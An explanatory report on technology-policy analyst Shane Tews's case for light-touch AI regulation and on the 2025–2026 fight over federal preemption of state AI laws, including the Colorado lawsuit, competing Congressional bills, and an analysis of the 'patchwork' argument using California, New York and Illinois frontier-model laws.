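# Shane Tews on light-touch federal AI regulation in the United States

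## Who is Shane Tews, and what is the dispute over US AI law?

Shane Tews is an American technology-policy analyst and a nonresident senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington. She hosts AEI's podcast "Explain to Shane" and works on cybersecurity, privacy, broadband, internet governance and, increasingly, artificial intelligence, where she favors few new rules. The United States has no general federal statute on AI. Many states have passed their own laws, and since 2025 the White House and some members of Congress have repeatedly tried to override them. The dispute is over both what rules AI needs and who should write them.

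### Career and affiliations

Tews began her career as a deputy associate director for cabinet affairs in President George H. W. Bush's White House. She also worked at the Department of Transportation, according to IGF's *Shane Tews*, a 2019 profile for the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy. She then became legislative director for Gary Franks, a Republican congressman from Connecticut. She next worked in government relations at Citizens for a Sound Economy, a free-market group, and at the Distilled Spirits Council, which represents liquor companies in Washington. In 2001 she moved to Verisign, the company that runs the .com and .net domains. She stayed until 2012, by which time she was vice president for global public policy, according to ICANNWiki's *Shane Tews*.

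By late 2016 Tews was a visiting fellow at AEI and, according to ITIF's *Shane Tews*, an outside consultant to Vrge Strategies, which advises technology companies on internet policy. Her podcast is based on the idea that policy debates make no progress unless people understand the technology. AEI describes it as a series of interviews with industry experts, which means that much of what appears under her name is other people's opinion. She was still using this format in the autumn of 2026, when she discussed age-verification laws with three guests in *Can We Verify Age Without Giving Up Our Privacy?* (Tews, 2026).

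Outside AEI, Tews is president of Logan Circle Strategies, an advisory firm. She was already running it in 2019, and Lawfare's contributor page, *Shane Tews*, still gave her that title in August 2026. According to the IGF profile, she coordinates clients' public policy on communications technology and cybersecurity there. Her published biographies don't name any clients, so readers cannot tell whether any client has a stake in AI legislation. In July 2026, TechFreedom, a Washington group that wants simple rules aimed at clear harms, listed her as chairman of its board.

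A biography from autumn 2025 by the cybersecurity company Forcepoint lists Tews as a board member of SeedAI, a nonprofit that works on AI policy. An undated biography at ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, also lists the seat. Neither shows that she still held it at the end of 2026.

### Explaining the internet, then AI

The law firm Carlton Fields had Tews on its podcast *No Password Required* in 2026, and the programme notes credited her with helping to introduce modems to the Bush White House and with explaining the internet to blank-faced legislators. Tews gave a plainer account in Forcepoint's *Navigating AI Policy*, a two-part podcast interview from autumn 2025. She said Verisign hired her because a previous job had taught her the commerce clause, the part of the Constitution that gives Congress power over trade between the states. She did not name the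 job, but it may have been at the Distilled Spirits Council, since liquor companies sell under different rules in every state. At Verisign she had to explain to regulators and legislators how the internet would work across state borders, and later across national ones. She added that the country is "having that state issue again with AI".

She draws lessons from those years, though loosely. One is to regulate outcomes rather than the technology, because a technical choice written into a rule tends to outlast the reason for it, and people then spend their time working around it. In the second part of Forcepoint's *Navigating AI Policy*, she said she would start AI policy with guidance, "as the Internet does", rather than hardened standards.

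Her other lesson is about lawmakers. The Arizona House of Representatives invited her to talk about AI and elections, then asked her to explain how to protect everyone in the state from AI. She complained that state officials imagine they can lock data down within their borders, when it is stored in a cloud spread over many places. She said cybersecurity experts needed a long time to get an audience that would listen, and that "maybe" some of what they learned will carry over to AI.

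One of Tews's own examples complicates her use of the internet as a precedent. Website owners have long used a file called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers to stay away, but nothing forces crawlers to obey. Tews said polite operators did, but AI agents are now "brute forcing right through" the request. Voluntary guidance of the kind she prefers worked while few people had much to gain by ignoring it, and failed when the data became valuable. She did not conclude that such guidance needs legal force. She suggested that copyright holders write off what AI companies have already taken and plan for what they will produce from 2026 on.

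### The terms of the dispute

**Light-touch regulation** means writing few rules specific to a technology and relying instead on existing law, voluntary standards and action against demonstrated harm. For example, Congress would pass no statute on chatbots, and prosecutors would use ordinary fraud law against a company whose chatbot cheats its customers.

**Sector-based regulation** leaves AI in each field to the agency that already oversees that field. The Food and Drug Administration would judge software that reads X-rays, and the road-safety regulator would judge a self-driving car. This approach is not necessarily light-touch, although people often treat the two terms as one. A sector agency can be as strict as its powers allow, and drug approval, for example, is strict.

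A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the newest flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These models are hard to fit into the sector-based approach because a hospital, a bank and a school may all use the same one, and no single agency oversees all three. Bronwyn Howell (2026), who, like Tews, writes for AEI, argued in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers cannot do this alone.

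**Federal preemption** occurs when federal law displaces state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it displaces. Courts can also infer preemption, either because a state law conflicts with a federal one or because federal rules already cover the whole subject. If Congress took over the regulation of AI training data, for instance, California could lose the power to require developers to post summaries of the data they use. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reviewed past practice and found that Congress rarely preempts an entire policy area. It usually divides authority with the states or lets federal and state law overlap.

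A **moratorium** is a temporary bar on making or enforcing state AI laws. Congress could, for example, forbid states to enforce AI laws for ten years without setting any federal standard in their place. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, asked for this type of bar in his testimony to Congress, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, and called it a "learning period moratorium". In the Forcepoint interview, Tews named Thierer as her "go to person" on how far existing law already covers AI, but that does not amount to endorsing his moratorium.

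### Attempts to override state law, 2025–2026

Andy Jung's June 2026 commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF) is the fullest short history of the federal attempts. Jung is a lawyer at TechFreedom, whose board Tews chairs. He thinks federal oversight of AI is well founded in policy and in the Constitution, but he is frank about how badly the attempts have gone.

In June 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to that year's budget bill. The Senate's version made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money. State laws would have stayed on the books but gone unenforced, with no federal rules to replace them. The Senate rejected the proposal 99–1, a margin that is hard to attribute to party. According to Jung, the vote ended the proposal's momentum in Congress.

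President Trump took it up again in November, when he demanded one federal standard in place of a "patchwork" of fifty state regimes. Patchwork is the critics' word for differing AI laws in many states that one company must follow at once. In December he signed an executive order on a national policy framework for AI. The order struck down no state law. Trump instead directed four parts of the government to put pressure on the states:

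- The Department of Justice was to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws that it considered unconstitutional or already preempted.
- The Department of Commerce was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and declare the states concerned ineligible for money from the federal broadband programme.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
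- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain how far its existing power over deceptive practices overrides state law.

Only the Justice Department met the deadline of 11 March 2026. Jung reported that by late June Commerce had published neither its evaluation nor its funding notice, that the Federal Communications Commission could not begin until Commerce had finished, and that the Federal Trade Commission was more than two months late.

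The task force did get one result, against the Colorado AI Act. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the law on 9 April. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked the law three days after that. State legislators then moved to replace it with a narrower one. Jung does not expect this method to work widely, because a lawsuit reaches one statute at a time and the government relied in Colorado on a private company that was willing to sue. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that other states were regulating more, six months after the president had warned them not to.

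In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". The request was part of its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a set of recommendations for legislation with no legal force. Congress would have to decide which state laws impose such burdens, and the others would presumably survive. The same month, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws that conflict with its provisions.

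A bill from Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, took a less direct approach. It would make a federal centre for AI standards the hub for voluntary best practices, which Jung believes would let federal agencies occupy the field and so displace state law by implication. That seems optimistic, because a judge would need persuading that voluntary advice leaves the states no room to legislate.

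The most detailed proposal came on 4 June, two days after news of an executive order on voluntary cybersecurity reviews of new frontier models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would for three years preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, and could still apply their general laws.

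Trahan's office named some of the state rules the bill would override: California's law on training-data summaries, part of another California law on watermarking, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The office described those safety laws as "federalized", but the bill does not distinguish that from preempted. State attorneys general would enforce the federal version.

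Unlike the 2025 moratorium, this draft included federal duties. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework covering catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or of doing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day.

The draft still drew immediate criticism. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement that it would turn the present floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling. Safety groups also doubted that the preemption would stay as narrow as its sponsors said. Its scope depends mostly on the distinction between developing a model and deploying it, and a developer facing a state lawsuit would have a strong incentive to argue that a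 rule about use is really a rule about design. Anthropic, which would have been subject to the federal duties, wanted any preemption read narrowly and doubtful cases settled in the states' favour.

The draft had not become law when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. They take control in January 2027, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Juan Londono (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees an opening for light-touch legislation. He reasons that members of the new Congress want heavier rules, but the president, who does not want them, can veto them. The same standoff could just as easily produce no statute, and the states would then continue as before.

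As of early December, Congress has preempted no state AI law. The privacy group EPIC goes further and holds that no president or agency can erase one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That claim is well supported for presidents acting alone, since an executive order is not a statute. It is less certain for agencies, which can displace state law by regulation, but only within powers that Congress has given them. No statute plainly gives the Federal Communications Commission power over AI models. Some sponsors of federal bills have also moved away from preemption. The news outlet Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), counted three major proposals for a federal regulator, including one from Trahan, and none would override stronger state laws.

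## Why does Tews favour existing agencies over precaution and a new regulator?

Tews said in the Forcepoint interview that existing law already forbids most of what people fear from AI, and that governments began writing rules for AI too early. A fuller version of the argument appeared on AEI's blog in 2023, but she may not have written it.

### The 2023 article

AEI posted *Do We Need a Reboot?* (2023) on 14 July of that year, and the archived copies name no author. The article says that "we" had just hosted an event with two Stanford professors, Rob Reich and Jeremy Weinstein. According to the event page, AEI's *System Error* (2023), Tews and her colleague Brent Orrell were the AEI scholars who took part, so they are the most likely authors. But "we" could also mean the institute, so the article is not reliable evidence of Tews's own opinion.

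Its argument starts from negativity bias, the tendency to give possible losses more weight than possible gains, which leads people to notice what AI might break and overlook what would be lost by pausing research. Regulating before harm appears can itself do harm by delaying or blocking useful products: "Caution looks prudent and 'free'—but often it is neither." Federal agencies are already at work on AI. The paper concludes that regulators should weigh risks and rewards together, and that AI should not be exempt from scrutiny or regulation.

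Reich and Weinstein worry about engineers who optimize one measure and ignore the people it hurts, and the article calls this "a fair criticism" of optimizing without thought. It also acknowledges that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, might not cover AI. That uncertainty matters to anyone who wants few rules in advance, because courts can deal with harm afterwards only if victims can sue.

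The article's only figure for the economic gains that caution might forgo comes from the consulting firm McKinsey, which estimated in June 2023 that AI, fully deployed, could add $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year to the world economy. The article quotes the range correctly, but about two thirds of it comes from older kinds of machine learning and other data analysis, and the rest from generative AI. The range is also the potential gain if businesses put AI to all the uses McKinsey had in mind. McKinsey estimated that generative AI would add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth up to 2040, depending on how fast firms adopted it and whether workers moved to other tasks.

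The article adds that almost all the long-term benefit depends on adopting AI early. But McKinsey was not comparing different kinds of regulation. If a safety review delayed a new model by a month, the public would lose only a month of that model's advantage over the one already on sale. The trillions are a good reason not to ban AI, but a poor measure of what the public would lose through safety reviews.

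### What Tews said in 2025

The two-part Forcepoint interview is a better guide to Tews's views. It dates from between 2 October and 14 November 2025, judging by the events the speakers mention. When Rachael Lyon, one of the hosts, asked about state and federal rules, Tews replied, "We don't need brand new laws for artificial intelligence." She said that existing laws protecting consumers from harm also apply in the digital world, and that most of the conduct she looks at is already illegal.

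This is an argument for technology-neutral law, which addresses conduct or harm regardless of the tool used. Tews acknowledged that existing law may have gaps because legislators wrote some statutes in "analog times". She would have them look for "the delta", the part the old wording misses, and address it.

On personal data she goes further and wants a new federal statute. She said the country is "really ready for" a national data protection and privacy bill, partly because Europe and California now set the rules by default. She said she had apparently agreed to let a company market to her when she refinanced her mortgage, and now another company has her details and calls all the time, and she can't make it stop. Such a statute would bind AI companies along with everyone else, though it would not be an AI law, and it is hard to describe it as light-touch regulation.

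For AI products, Tews's remedy is disclosure. In the second part of the Forcepoint interview, she proposed that an app show the three or five things about it that would alarm her most, colour-coded if necessary, and tell her when they change. Users who dislike the terms can choose not to use the app. She admitted that most people would accept the sale of their data for a 10 per cent discount or free shipping. Disclosure also does little for people who never chose the product, such as job applicants when an employer uses AI to sort applications.

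Tews raised one possible gap herself. If she asked several AI agents to plan a trip to Scotland, they would need her passwords, and she did not know whether she would also have to turn off two-factor authentication (the second identity check at login). She said people need to think this through with consumers in mind, but she did not name a law that covers it.

She was harsher about early efforts to regulate AI. She said that many proposals from the process that began with the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain were "really nanny state rules" for something barely a year old, and she was content when the Trump administration pulled out. The summit's own declaration had no legal force, which makes it much closer to the guidance she prefers than her description suggests. She also called fear-mongering about AI unnecessary because "most of it has not actually been applied", but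 a lack of harm so far is weak evidence of safety if people have hardly used the technology.

Critics of precaution often point to Europe. Lyon quoted an article by Tews reporting that 20 of the world's 25 most valuable technology companies were American and one was European. The article also quoted a German bank's remark that Europe leads in regulating AI while other regions lead in developing it and making money from it. When Lyon asked how to balance innovation and regulation, Tews said that American venture capitalists can absorb nine failures for one great success but European investors cannot, so founders take their ideas to the United States. If she is right, Europe's lag is poor evidence of how much precautionary rules hold back innovation.

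### Do existing agencies already cover AI?

The 2023 article lists five federal bodies that were working on AI, but only three of them can enforce rules against companies. The other two are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president.

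The three regulators act at different times:

- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets vehicle standards and can order recalls, but carmakers certify their own compliance and sell without its approval.
- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission pursues employers for discrimination, usually after a worker complains.
- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines many medical products before anyone may sell them.

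The FDA's review of diagnostic software shows the sector-based approach at its best. The developer first states an intended use, such as finding signs of a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, and that claim legally makes the software a medical device. The FDA then places it in one of three risk classes, and how much evidence the developer must provide depends largely on the class. For most image-reading tools, the developer must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which may not require a new clinical trial. A new kind of tool with moderate risk goes through a separate review, and the riskiest devices need full approval. After the sale, the manufacturer must report serious injuries and malfunctions, and a major change to the software needs another review unless the FDA approved a plan for such changes in advance.

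In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first tool to screen for diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading the image. The developer had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified about 87 per cent of the patients who had more than mild disease, and about 90 per cent of those who did not. A clinic can use those numbers to judge whether the tool is good enough for its patients.

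This success complicates the argument against precaution. The FDA, an existing agency, was itself being precautionary when it required proof in advance for IDx-DR, because a wrong result can lead to a patient losing their sight. Anyone who cites the FDA as evidence that the government already handles AI is relying on the kind of rule that the 2023 article criticizes.

The FDA's method also depends on a product's intended use, and a general-purpose model has no specific one. Suppose a company releases a chatbot for writing, coding and answering questions, and makes no medical claims about it. The FDA has no device to review. If a doctor pastes an X-ray into the chatbot, a state medical board or a malpractice court may deal with the doctor. If a company uses the same chatbot to reject job applicants, the employment commission may pursue the employer. Each authority acts once someone has used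 the model in its field, and none of the five bodies on the article's list has a legal duty to approve the model before then.

The White House has partly filled this gap without a statute. Shakeel Hashim describes approval before release as, in effect, the Trump administration's current approach in Transformer's weekly briefing, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A White House group called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Yet the framework the White House sent to Congress in March 2026 opposed a new rulemaking body for AI and preferred existing agencies. In *The White House Got AI Right. Congress Could Still Get It Wrong* (Longe, 2026), Edward Longe of the James Madison Institute welcomed the framework at the time as Washington's first serious attempt to govern AI. The administration seems to have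 found within the year that existing agencies were not enough for the newest models. Tews did not say in the interview who, if anyone, should examine a general-purpose model before its release.

### When does precaution make sense?

The precautionary principle is the view that when possible harm is serious, regulation should come before the harm has been shown. In the 2023 article it means "regulate-first", more or less whatever the cost. The best-known official version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is milder. Under it, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. Limiting the principle to "cost-effective" measures already requires weighing costs against benefits, as the article recommends. The remaining dispute is over how to act when nobody knows the probability of a disaster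 and it may be too late to act by the time they find out.

Waiting for harm before acting works well when someone notices the harm, can trace it to a cause and can put it right. A prosecutor can recover money lost to chatbot fraud, and other companies will take note. Some AI risks don't meet these conditions. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, cannot recall the copies, and a company that causes a large enough disaster cannot pay for the damage.

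A precaution is worth taking if the expected harm it prevents is greater than its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a month of testing costs the public $1 billion in lost benefits and that a disaster would cost $1 trillion. The testing is worth it if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change with any confidence, so critics complain of guesswork, but they are also guessing when they assume the change is too small to matter.

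Recent events have strengthened the case for acting early. Charlie Bullock, who supports federal rules for frontier models, writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that Trump officials had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. He says their position shifted remarkably in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Hashim and colleagues reported that in early December the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Banks, hospitals and government departments rely on much the same encryption, so the problem doesn't belong to any one sector's regulator. A method of attack can spread in a day, far faster than the years it takes to replace the encryption.

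Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress failed when it left social media companies to regulate themselves, and that it must not fail again with AI. Tews draws a different lesson from social media. She told Forcepoint that parents who worry about it should not give their child a phone. Whether or not that advice works for Instagram, it has no equivalent for a cyberattack, because a person can't opt out of the power grid.

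The 2023 article contains the best reply to the case for precaution. People can imagine a worst case for any technology, and "worst-case scenarios put fear in the regulatory driver's seat". AI might also solve existential problems, so delay can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. This is persuasive against an indefinite pause but much less so against compulsory testing, because nobody can weigh risks against rewards until someone has measured the risks, and a developer has an interest in finding them small.

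Tews is herself precautionary about data. She told Forcepoint that a government backdoor into encrypted messages is "insane", since criminals will attack it until it opens. She opposes age checks that make companies collect more data about children because once a company has gathered data, "you've got it", and most companies do not delete it. In both cases she would stop the system before it fails because nobody could undo the damage. She can point to past breaches, though, including China's theft of officials' data through a portal that the government had required phone carriers to build. Backdoors and age checks are also government mandates, so opposing them is consistent with her distrust of mandates. But her argument that some damage is permanent applies equally to a dangerous AI model.

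### Three bills for a regulator in the Commerce Department

The three proposals before Congress in early December 2026 would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it run evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who does the testing and how much the government decides in advance, according to Hashim and colleagues:

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | What the government decides |
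|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Independent organizations | Whether to block a dangerous model; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent organizations | Whether to approve each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Which safety standards a model must meet, and whether to block it |

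The FRONTIER Act is the closest to what Tews has said she wants. Jay Obernolte introduced the original bill in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the bill's duties grew with the size of the developer and included independent audits, incident reports and model cards. Model cards are published summaries of how a model works and where it fails. Tews reads such documents and wants companies to be "brutally honest" in them. But she has said she prefers guidance, and a power to block a model goes far beyond that.

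The MONITOR Act would create a licence, much like the FDA's approval of high-risk devices. The licensing office would have a harder job than the FDA, which can check whether a piece of software finds eye disease. The office would have to work out what a model might do for anyone who used it, and a model could pass every test for dangerous abilities and still have one that nobody thought to test for.

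The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of these proposals. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, announced an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), released by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Under the draft, evaluators would test models even before a company used them internally. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of the work. Hashim points out that this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. This approach is purely precautionary, because it would restrict research before there was a product to judge. The draft would give these powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already exists within NIST, so the distinction between an existing agency and a new regulator is less clear than it sounds.

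Another part of the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability applies after the harm, as Tews prefers, and would partly clarify who can be sued, but this would still be a new law written for AI. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, although emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately. Hashim objects that 18 months is too long to go without protection. Tews's general warning about rules that outlast their reasons suggests the opposite worry, that standards written for today's models would be outdated by the time they took effect.

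Tews does not appear to have commented publicly on any of the three bills. Her colleague Howell addressed the choice between regulating frontier models and regulating sectors on 4 December. Tews's podcast that autumn was about children online. *Social Media Bans for Kids* (Tews, 2026), from September, covered laws that keep minors off social media, and in October she discussed age verification.

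## What does Tews say about overriding state AI laws, and is the patchwork argument sound?

Tews thinks state borders are a poor fit for AI, but in the Forcepoint interview she did not ask Congress to override state AI laws. Several of her allies do ask for that, and they make most of the patchwork argument.

### What Tews has said

In the Forcepoint interview, Rachael Lyon asked Tews how she saw a way forward between state-by-state and federal regulation. Tews replied that AI needs no brand new laws. That reply leaves open which level of government should fill any gaps in existing law, and whether Congress should override the AI laws that states already have.

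Much of the existing law she relies on is state law. Every state has a statute against deceptive business practices, and states write most of the law on fraud, contracts and personal injury. If Congress overrode every state rule that applies to AI, it would remove part of the protection that, in her view, makes new AI laws unnecessary. Her position therefore fits best with preemption that leaves general laws in place. The 2025 moratorium gained such an exception during the Senate negotiations, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

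Tews criticized state lawmaking most pointedly in the second part of the Forcepoint interview, where she complained about Arizona's wish to confine data to the state. She expected to speak at the Arizona House on 14 November 2025 and had sent in draft testimony. Holloway (2025), in *Arizona House Prepares For Cutting-Edge AI And Election Integrity Hearing*, listed the witnesses for a hearing there that day, and MacDonald-Evoy (2025), in *Arizona lawmakers consider election threats posed by AI*, reported what they said. Neither names Tews. David Inserra of the Cato Institute argued, much as she does, that states should apply their existing laws on fraud and harassment. Rachel Keshel, a Republican on the committee who usually opposes regulation, said it might be needed this time.

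Tews also compared AI rules to traffic rules. Washington, DC, has banned right turns on red lights, and drivers who cross the bridge to Virginia have to remember that they can turn there. She expects AI companies to have the same trouble between France and Liechtenstein. She was answering a question about countries, but her example is two American jurisdictions. It suggests that differing rules can be manageable, because a driver who never turns on red obeys the law in both places and loses only some time. Tews hoped for shared guidance, but asked "who are we willing to follow?" and did not answer.

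Tews is more definite about personal data. She wants a national privacy law, but she did not say whether it should override California's. Disagreement over that question helped stop a privacy bill in Congress in 2022.

Tews's views on state AI laws are therefore only a leaning, and she named no federal AI rule to replace those laws. Other people's proposals can't be treated as hers. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law, who argues for federal authority over AI development, recorded a podcast with her in June 2026. The published summary of Frazier and Tews (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, lists the topics as an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, jobs and education. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, said that preemption would take a bipartisan deal, but he was speaking for himself and not for Tews, who chairs his organization's board.

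### The patchwork argument, step by step

The argument starts with AI services crossing state lines, as when a developer trains one model and serves customers in Texas and Vermont from the same data centre. Frazier told the House Judiciary Committee that constitutional principles already settle what each level of government may do, but that muddled court decisions on the commerce clause have obscured them. The courts are unlikely to strike down many state AI laws under that clause. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Supporters of preemption therefore need Congress to override state laws. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* rejects comparing AI to "pencils and pork bellies" and argues that piecemeal rules do far more damage to AI than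 to such goods.

The International Center for Law and Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* criticizes states for defining AI differently and adding their own requirements for disclosures, impact assessments, reports and audits. Much of the cost of complying is fixed, since a lawyer charges about the same to read a statute whether the client has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If ten state regimes each cost a company $200,000 a year (an invented figure), the total of $2 million is 40 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $5 million, and 0.04 per cent for one that takes in $5 billion.

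It follows that small firms suffer most. Thierer made this point about "Little Tech" in his House testimony, though he was describing European rules. a16z's *Who Regulates AI*, a conversation between Frazier and two of the venture capital firm's executives, makes a similar case for consistent rules on AI development in all 50 states. The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it has money at stake.

The last step in the patchwork argument is that the strictest large state sets the rule for everyone. Thierer told the same House hearing that states cannot serve as laboratories when one or two of them impose their rules on the whole country. Will Rinehart, a colleague of Tews at AEI, told Reason, a libertarian magazine, that any comprehensive California law would probably become the "de facto national standard", because so many AI companies are based there and the market is so large. Ziosi (2026)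 also expects California's choices to matter across the country and abroad, in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how the state is carrying out its frontier AI law.

This step is in tension with the one about cost. If every company follows California's rules, each has only one rulebook to read, and the expense of dealing with fifty disappears. The remaining objection is that voters in Ohio can't remove the California legislators who wrote the rules, which is fair but separate from cost. Companies face both problems only if obeying the strictest state's law still puts them in breach of another's, and that depends on the statutes.

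### One developer under three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models, which share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

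Suppose a large developer discovers an incident at 9 am on Monday 1 March 2027 that counts as critical under both the California and the New York laws. New York's deadline is 9 am on Thursday 4 March, and California's is 16 March. The developer can meet both deadlines by sending the same facts to both states by 9 am on Thursday. From 2028 it also hires an auditor for Illinois, and the other two states do not forbid this. On these points, the developer can obey all three laws by following the strictest requirement on each.

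Reporting to both states within three days has drawbacks. The developer has little time to investigate, so its first report will contain some guesswork, and California will get a rougher account than it would have on the fifteenth day. Officials in the two states may then ask different follow-up questions. Lawyers must also check before New York's deadline whether the event meets each state's definition of an incident. All of this is duplicated work rather than a true conflict between state laws, which would arise if, say, Illinois ordered the developer to publish part of its audit and New York ordered it to keep the same part secret.

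Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the differences between those two laws minor but meaningful, and the convergence overwhelming. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus on published safety frameworks, including bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* points out that much of SB 53 turns into law what the major companies say they already do, so the extra work may also be modest.

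The argument about small firms hardly applies here, because California and New York place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Companies of that size can afford lawyers to review three statutes.

### How large is the patchwork?

Supporters of preemption often cite the number of state AI bills. Legislatures were considering more than 1,500 in 2026, according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). But most bills never become law. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, found that 136 of 1,136 were enacted in 2025. Goodwin cites a Stanford University report that gives the number as 150, and the Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites 219, from another database. The totals differ partly because researchers disagree about what counts as an AI bill. Even the highest total averages fewer than five laws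 per state.

Many of those laws impose few requirements on AI companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) describes the vast majority of the 2025 bills as harmless because they did things such as set up study committees or punish people who distribute AI-generated child pornography. Hayden, who writes for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, says 12 per cent of state AI laws are aimed at developers. If that share holds for the 136 laws of 2025, about 16 of them were aimed at developers. The figure depends on who counts as a developer, since a company that adapts another firm's model might or might not qualify.

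The Carnegie Endowment found in September 2025 that the conflict companies feared between state laws had not appeared. None of the three frontier laws was in force then, so the finding is dated, but the comparison above still supports it.

Supporters reply that the number of laws is a poor measure of how much they burden companies. R Street argues that even state rules that look light may burden AI heavily, and one broad law in California could cost companies more than a hundred study committees would elsewhere. That is a good reply, but counting hostile bills is no better. A more useful figure would be how much companies spend to comply with each additional state law, which none of these counts measures.

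The patchwork argument is stronger for businesses that use AI than for those that build frontier models. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring decisions, and New York City requires an annual bias audit of many automated hiring tools. Connecticut's omnibus bill covers employment algorithms, companion chatbots and labels for synthetic content, according to Kelley Drye's *AI Regulatory Roundup*. A $500 million threshold does not help a company with sixty employees that hires in all three places.

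Colorado's AI Act was the most ambitious law of this kind. The 2024 version required developers and business users to take reasonable care against discrimination when AI helped decide who got a job, a loan or a home. Business users also had to assess the impact of their systems, though those with fewer than 50 employees could be exempt from some duties. Legislators postponed the start to June 2026, and xAI's lawsuit stopped enforcement before then. The state then overhauled the law, as the law firm Paul, Weiss discussed that May in its *AI Policy Update* (2026).

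The 2024 act is therefore no longer a fair example of the rules companies must follow. Opponents of preemption can say Colorado corrected its own mistake without Congress, but supporters can answer that businesses spent two years preparing for duties that never took effect, and that the state needed a federal lawsuit to make it act faster.

### A moratorium, a ceiling or a floor?

People on both sides often speak of "preemption" as if it were a single policy. A moratorium only suspends state AI laws, while a federal ceiling sets a national rule and bars states from going further. A federal floor also sets a national rule, but lets states add to it. The difference is easiest to see with the developer above. Here the invented federal law requires incident reports within 15 days and no audit:

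| Option | Federal duty | New York's 72-hour deadline | Illinois's annual audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | None | Suspended | Suspended |
| Federal ceiling | Report within 15 days | Void | Void |
| Federal floor | Report within 15 days | Still applies | Still applies |

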